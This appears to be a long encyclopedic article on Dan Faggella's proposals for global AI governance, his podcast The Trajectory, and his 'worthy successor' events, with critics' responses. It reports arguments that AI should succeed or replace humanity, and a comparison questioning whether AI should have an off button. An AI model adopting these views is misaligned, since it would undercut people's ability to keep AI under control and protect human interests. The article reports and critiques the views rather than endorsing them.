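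That article describes a November 2024 meeting of the AI Futures group in Paris, when the OECD was merging its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental body. Some participants feared that people would lose control of advanced AI, but most were reluctant to treat this as a near-term priority. They agreed more readily on planning for several scenarios and studying AI's effects on particular industries, such as banking. Emerj called the meeting a rare candid discussion of AGI at the OECD.

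### "We unite or we fight"

Faggella had wanted international bodies to have that discussion for years. In *The International Governance of AI*, he wrote that the UN and INTERPOL called on him to talk about near-term security issues, such as deepfakes and policing, and that he hoped to move the conversation toward what would come after humanity. His account undercuts the Lifeboat Foundation's statement that such organizations also call on him about "existential risks". The essay is undated but mentions Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, announced in July 2019.

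Faggella expected very powerful AI, and devices that enhance the human brain, to become practical between about 2040 and 2060. He thought whoever controlled them would have an advantage no rival could overcome, and might rule the last human empire. The United States and China would therefore race to control them first, while most weaker countries tried to regulate them. He thought this would happen by default, because he believes that people and governments always act in their own interest. He feared that the race would end in a war fought with autonomous and nuclear weapons, possibly killing everyone.

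To prevent this, he proposed a global governance body with two functions. The first, "steering", is to maintain a map of possible futures for intelligent life, marked as desirable or undesirable, with the support of governments and the public. The second, "transparency", is to set rules for developing AI and brain technology and to catch anyone who stockpiles it, uses it aggressively or develops it recklessly. A global task force would do the monitoring, under rules far more complex than today's nuclear non-proliferation agreements.

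Governments would plan backward from very distant goals. After agreeing on those, they would agree on good and bad outcomes over the next 100 to 200 years, then over the next 20 to 60, and only then settle current policy and decide what each country and organization should do. Faggella also recommended student exchanges, real-time translation software and freer communication between Americans and Chinese, so that people in rival countries would trust each other more.

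The AI Futures group does a little of the steering by exploring scenarios and suggesting policies. Its mandate includes nothing like the monitoring, which is harder. Faggella does not say who would sit on the global body he proposes, how it would reach decisions or what it could do to a country that broke the rules.

The most serious objection is that the leading powers have no reason to join. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain an industry it leads, and that lasting AI governance may come only after a crisis. Faggella's own premises strengthen this objection, because if governments always pursue their own advantage, the one that is ahead will not let inspectors slow it down. He concedes much of this in the essay, writing that agreement on desirable futures, the first step of his plan, is "probably impossible", and that governing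 the technology openly may also be impossible, partly because AI is "just code".

He replies that any workable arrangement has to start from selfishness, because he thinks it unrealistic to persuade everyone to share one morality or stop being selfish. He wants an international order that benefits people broadly and "hedges directly against selfish motives". The argument works if every power believes that a race would destroy it along with its rivals, because cooperation is then the selfish choice. But each power would still need to know that the others weren't cheating. He offers no method for checking this, and he ends the essay by leaving open whether solidarity or selfishness will prove stronger.

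Others doubt that a single global body is the right aim. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that only networks of separate institutions can keep up with AI, and that governments should expand these networks instead of consolidating them. Faggella's view partly supports theirs, since he also worries that AI will advance too fast for any bureaucracy.

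Kerstin Vignard, then deputy director of the UN's disarmament research institute, questioned the idea of an "AI arms race" at the June 2019 session in Geneva. Vignard agreed that countries were competing fiercely over AI, but said the competition was not about weapons as such. This objection does little to weaken Faggella's argument, which depends on the competition and the power the winner would gain, whether or not it is called an arms race.

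Faggella himself questions whether governing the AI race would be desirable, even if it were practical. An uncontrolled race might produce a more capable AI, better able to survive and spread through the galaxy, and he admits that nobody can tell which path would lead to less suffering. Because he values intelligence beyond humanity so highly, this doubt weakens the case for preventing the race, but not the case for preventing a war that could end intelligent life on Earth.

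In March 2026, his Lifeboat Foundation biography still recommended the essay and named AGI governance as a subject of The Trajectory. He evidently had not disowned the proposal, but it is unclear from the recommendation whether he would still defend its details, including the dates of 2040 to 2060.

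## The Trajectory and the worthy successor events, 2024 to 2026

Faggella used The Trajectory to pursue the long-term questions he had raised at Emerj in 2018. The show began with the politics of AGI. By the end of 2025 he was concentrating on one idea, the worthy successor, and had held invitation-only events about it in San Francisco and New York.

### A business publisher takes up AGI

The Trajectory published a welcome episode on 7 March 2024 and an interview with Yoshua Bengio two days later. On 11 March Emerj announced the show to its business audience by playing part of that interview on AI in Business.

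Faggella said the show was about the "realpolitik" of AGI, meaning its politics seen in terms of power and self-interest. In Emerj's written announcement, he listed three questions. Who are the powerful players in AGI, and what are their incentives? What kind of posthuman future are people moving toward, or should they be moving toward? What should people do about it?

Faggella thought the time was right because governments had begun to take AI seriously. The UN's secretary-general was warning that it might threaten human existence, the Biden administration had restricted exports of AI hardware to China, and the European Union was preparing a law. Emerj also had ten years of contacts. He added that investment in AGI had grown 50-fold between 2012 and 2020, but that figure probably describes AI in general, since few investors were funding AGI in 2012.

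Faggella complained that people argued about whether to speed AI up or slow it down, and how to make it safe, without asking what they were building it for. He also complained that they moralized, with founders calling any regulation anti-capitalist and policymakers accusing founders of caring only about profit. He promised to ask guests about the distant future and to talk openly about incentives.

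The first complaint is only partly fair. Faggella called disputes about speed and safety "minor disagreements" compared with the question of purpose, but if AGI arrives quickly and goes wrong, nobody will get to choose a purpose for it. A year later, though, he was describing his project as a case for slowing down.

### The series

The first interviews were part of a series called AGI Destinations. Its first two guests were Bengio, who argued against rushing to AGI, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who argued in April for a pause before anyone builds it.

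The Worthy Successor series began later in 2024 with Nick Bostrom. An episode list for The Trajectory dates the third episode, an almost 90-minute interview with the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, to 23 August. The sixth, The Trajectory's *Joscha Bach*, is described in its notes as the "final installment", but Faggella soon returned to the subject. The series had reached episode 30 when he interviewed the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton, in The Trajectory's *Benjamin Bratton*.

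In between, Emerj started a series on governing AGI. It opened on 15 November 2024 with Sébastien Krier, who works on AI policy, and continued two weeks later with a conversation about cooperation and competition between the United States and China. The next four guests on The Trajectory's episode list included Andrea Miotti, Connor Leahy and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all prominent opponents of the race to AGI.

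By May 2026 The Trajectory had 57 episodes, or about one every two weeks since the launch. About half belonged to the Worthy Successor series. The launch announcement did not use the term, but according to the show's current standard description, guests discuss how to "define and create a worthy successor". Faggella launched the show with an open question about which posthuman future to aim for, and the new description contains much of his own answer.

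### What a worthy successor is

Faggella's essay *A Worthy Successor – The Purpose of AGI* defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It must be conscious, because he thinks moral value depends on experience, and it must have what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing and to produce new abilities and experiences for itself. He regards creating such a mind as the proper purpose of AGI, but he would first slow AI development so that people can work out what they ought to build.

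The definition depends on a preference, so people could disagree about the same machine. Someone who cares most about human survival might never prefer a successor. Faggella's two traits make the standard more definite, but the first, consciousness, is very hard to check because scientists have no agreed test for it in machines. If people handed the future to a system that only appeared to be conscious, they would have given up everything he considers worth preserving. This is a strong reason to delay, even for someone with no special attachment to the human species.

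The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems, interviewed Faggella two months after the launch. In the interview, *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), he spent about 16 minutes on whether humanity should eventually create AGI and another 15 on what would make a successor worthy.

### How guests answer

In the Worthy Successor interviews, Faggella asks which kinds of posthuman intelligence deserve to steer the future. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist who was then an AI strategist at the company Liquid AI, accepted the question without disputing its premise. The episode's title summarizes his answer as an AGI built "to play the longest games", which suggests a mind that considers the very distant consequences of its actions. Sandberg's episode is about "blooming the space of intelligence and value", which would favor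 a wide variety of minds over a single ideal one.

Joe Carlsmith works on AI alignment and the philosophy of value. He was a senior adviser at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy but appeared in a personal capacity. The full title of The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith* describes the successor as "a wiser, AI-powered civilization". A civilization can become wiser while people are still part of it. On that reading, humanity might hand the future to a better version of its own society without needing a machine to take its place.

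Others rejected the plan more directly. Yudkowsky, best known for arguing that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone, discussed enhancing humans as a safer route. Miotti, who campaigns against developing superintelligence, argued for a "human-first" future.

Faggella deserves credit for inviting these people, since many advocates interview only their allies. But Yudkowsky, Miotti and Leahy all appeared in the governance series, which is mainly about how to manage the race to AGI. Someone who listened only to the Worthy Successor episodes would miss some of the strongest opponents of the idea.

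### San Francisco, June 2025

Faggella held a symposium on the "posthuman transition" in San Francisco in June 2025, the year he seems to have stopped running Emerj. WIRED reported about 100 guests in *Inside the AI Party at the End of the World*. Tangermann, who summarized WIRED's report for the technology site Futurism in *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*, wrote that the event took place in a $30 million mansion. Faggella wrote on LinkedIn that the guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". The claim about philosophers is an organizer's boast that many philosophers who write about AGI would dispute.

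He told WIRED that he held the event because people at the big AI laboratories know AGI is likely to end humanity but don't discuss it, since "the incentives don't permit it". He had made the same complaint about the public debate when he launched The Trajectory. A private gathering could let employees say things that would embarrass their companies in public, but it would not change the commercial pressure to build AGI quickly.

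Speakers argued that an advanced AI might discover deeper, more universal values than any humans know, in which case training it to copy present human preferences would be a mistake. They also said that people should teach machines to pursue "the good", and warned against enslaving a being that could suffer. In his own talk, Faggella drew on the philosophers Baruch Spinoza and Friedrich Nietzsche and urged people to look for undiscovered value in the universe.

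The argument about undiscovered values has a practical difficulty. If an AI claimed to have found a value humans had never understood, people would have to decide whether it was a discovery or an error by judging it against the values they already had, or else trust the AI.

Tangermann reports that Faggella also told WIRED his group, if anything, favored slower AI development, so that people could check where they were heading. That fits his earlier proposal for a global body to monitor AI development. He therefore agrees with pause campaigners such as Tallinn about what to do next, but he wants the extra time to choose a better replacement for humans, while many of them want it to keep humans in control.

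### New York, September 2025

The next symposium took place that September at the New York Academy of Sciences, again by invitation only. Sigal Samuel attended for Vox on the condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name. According to her article, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy.

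Faggella told the audience that they could tie all their moral aspirations to "23 chromosomes" forever, or they could ask "the cosmic questions". He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He said the flame may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, but humans may not be its best carriers. If AI could spread it much further, and create kinds of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine, he said, perhaps people should let it. The audience applauded loudly.

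Brad Carson, a former member of Congress and one of the speakers, rejected this. He said he wanted AI to help human beings flourish and that it could remain "just a tool". Faggella called him brave for coming and told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

The guests also disagreed with each other. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution. He accepted that only a select group of people would survive the change. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be acceptable if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Both futures fall short of Faggella's stated standard, because a machine trained on human text may be neither conscious nor able to develop new kinds of value.

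Samuel concluded that the belief in AI as humanity's rightful heir, which Vox calls "AI successionism", is no longer a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. The guest list is some evidence of that, but it shows only that people at important institutions were interested enough to attend, and Carson's presence shows that not everyone who attended shared the belief. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a critic of Silicon Valley, was more cautious, telling the Wall Street Journal that few people hold the belief but that they have great influence. Landymore quotes the remark in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

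### Critics and sympathizers

The idea is older than Faggella's name for it. In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Google co-founder Larry Page arguing at a 2015 birthday party for Elon Musk that digital life was the desirable next step in "cosmic evolution". Much of the criticism of Faggella therefore also applies to others who share the idea.

Tangermann mainly objected that AGI was still a long way off, since the language models of mid-2025 failed at basic tasks. AI has advanced so much since then that this objection is now much weaker. It was also never an answer to Faggella's moral question, because people can ask what they ought to build long before they can build it.

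In Vox, Samuel objects to the successionist claim that humans should give way to a more valuable species. Samuel argues that things are valuable only to someone, never from a "cosmic vantage point", and that human beings are valuable to themselves. Samuel also accepts that humanity will change over thousands of years, and finds it inadequate to defend people only as they are now. Samuel therefore calls for a new humanism for deciding which changes to welcome.

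The essay *Why I am not a successionist* reaches a similar conclusion from personal loyalty. Its author would prefer humanity's actual descendants to spread over the planets, even if they did so more slowly and produced less total well-being than an AI would. The author agrees that it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction were almost inevitable, but objects to choosing one because it would be better than people. This distinction is useful because a worthy successor is far easier to accept as a last resort than as the goal of AI research.

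Faggella replies that this sort of loyalty is too narrow. He told the Wall Street Journal that the permanent home of moral value would not be "f*cking opposable thumbs". That is a good reply to anyone who thinks only human bodies can matter, but a weaker one to Samuel, who can agree that a conscious machine's life would matter to the machine and still deny that humans have any duty to make way for it. To establish that duty, Faggella would have to show that people should maximize value across the universe even if that means losing everyone they care about, which many moral philosophers reject.

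Landymore sees a contradiction in the outlook because its supporters call humanity expendable but also give it a vital role in the history of the universe, as the species that builds its own successor. Faggella can avoid this contradiction more easily than some other supporters. In his torch comparison, humans matter because they are conscious, and a successor would matter for the same reason, so his view doesn't depend on the universe having a purpose.

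Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, comes closest to being a prominent sympathizer in this coverage. He told the Wall Street Journal that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, replacing them would be "OK". He compared creating AI to having children, and asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did something wrong. Faggella's position is more demanding, because he wants people to decide what a successor must be like before they build it, and parents don't usually require a child to prove itself worthy first.

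His essay has also reached people seeking a different solution. *A path to human autonomy*, posted on the forum LessWrong, lists it as relevant reading alongside work by Tegmark and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The list includes proposals that conflict with one another, so the essay's inclusion means only that the author took it seriously.

### Successionist or accelerationist?

Vox discusses Faggella alongside effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began in 2022 and whose supporters want people to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological life. Both men are willing to see intelligence continue without humans, but Faggella calls for AI development to slow down.

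Vox also warns that successionists are gaining political power through links to the authoritarian right. It says several wealthy supporters, including Musk, Jeff Bezos, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, want to escape democratic governments by founding space colonies or privately run cities. This criticism doesn't fit Faggella well, because he has argued for stronger international control of AI.

He discussed the labels with the journalist Robert Wright on 7 January 2026. The topics listed for *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026) include whether Faggella is a "successionist", how successionism differs from accelerationism, which kinds of succession to avoid, and how the heads of AI companies justify their race to AGI. They spent more than seven minutes on whether it matters if an AI is sentient, and nearly as long on the two traits of a worthy successor.

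Vox published its account of the New York symposium on 28 May 2026, eight months after the event. Samuel then discussed successionism on the Vox podcast The Gray Area, in an episode about how the movement borrows from old religious ideas of salvation and why worshipping AI is dangerous.
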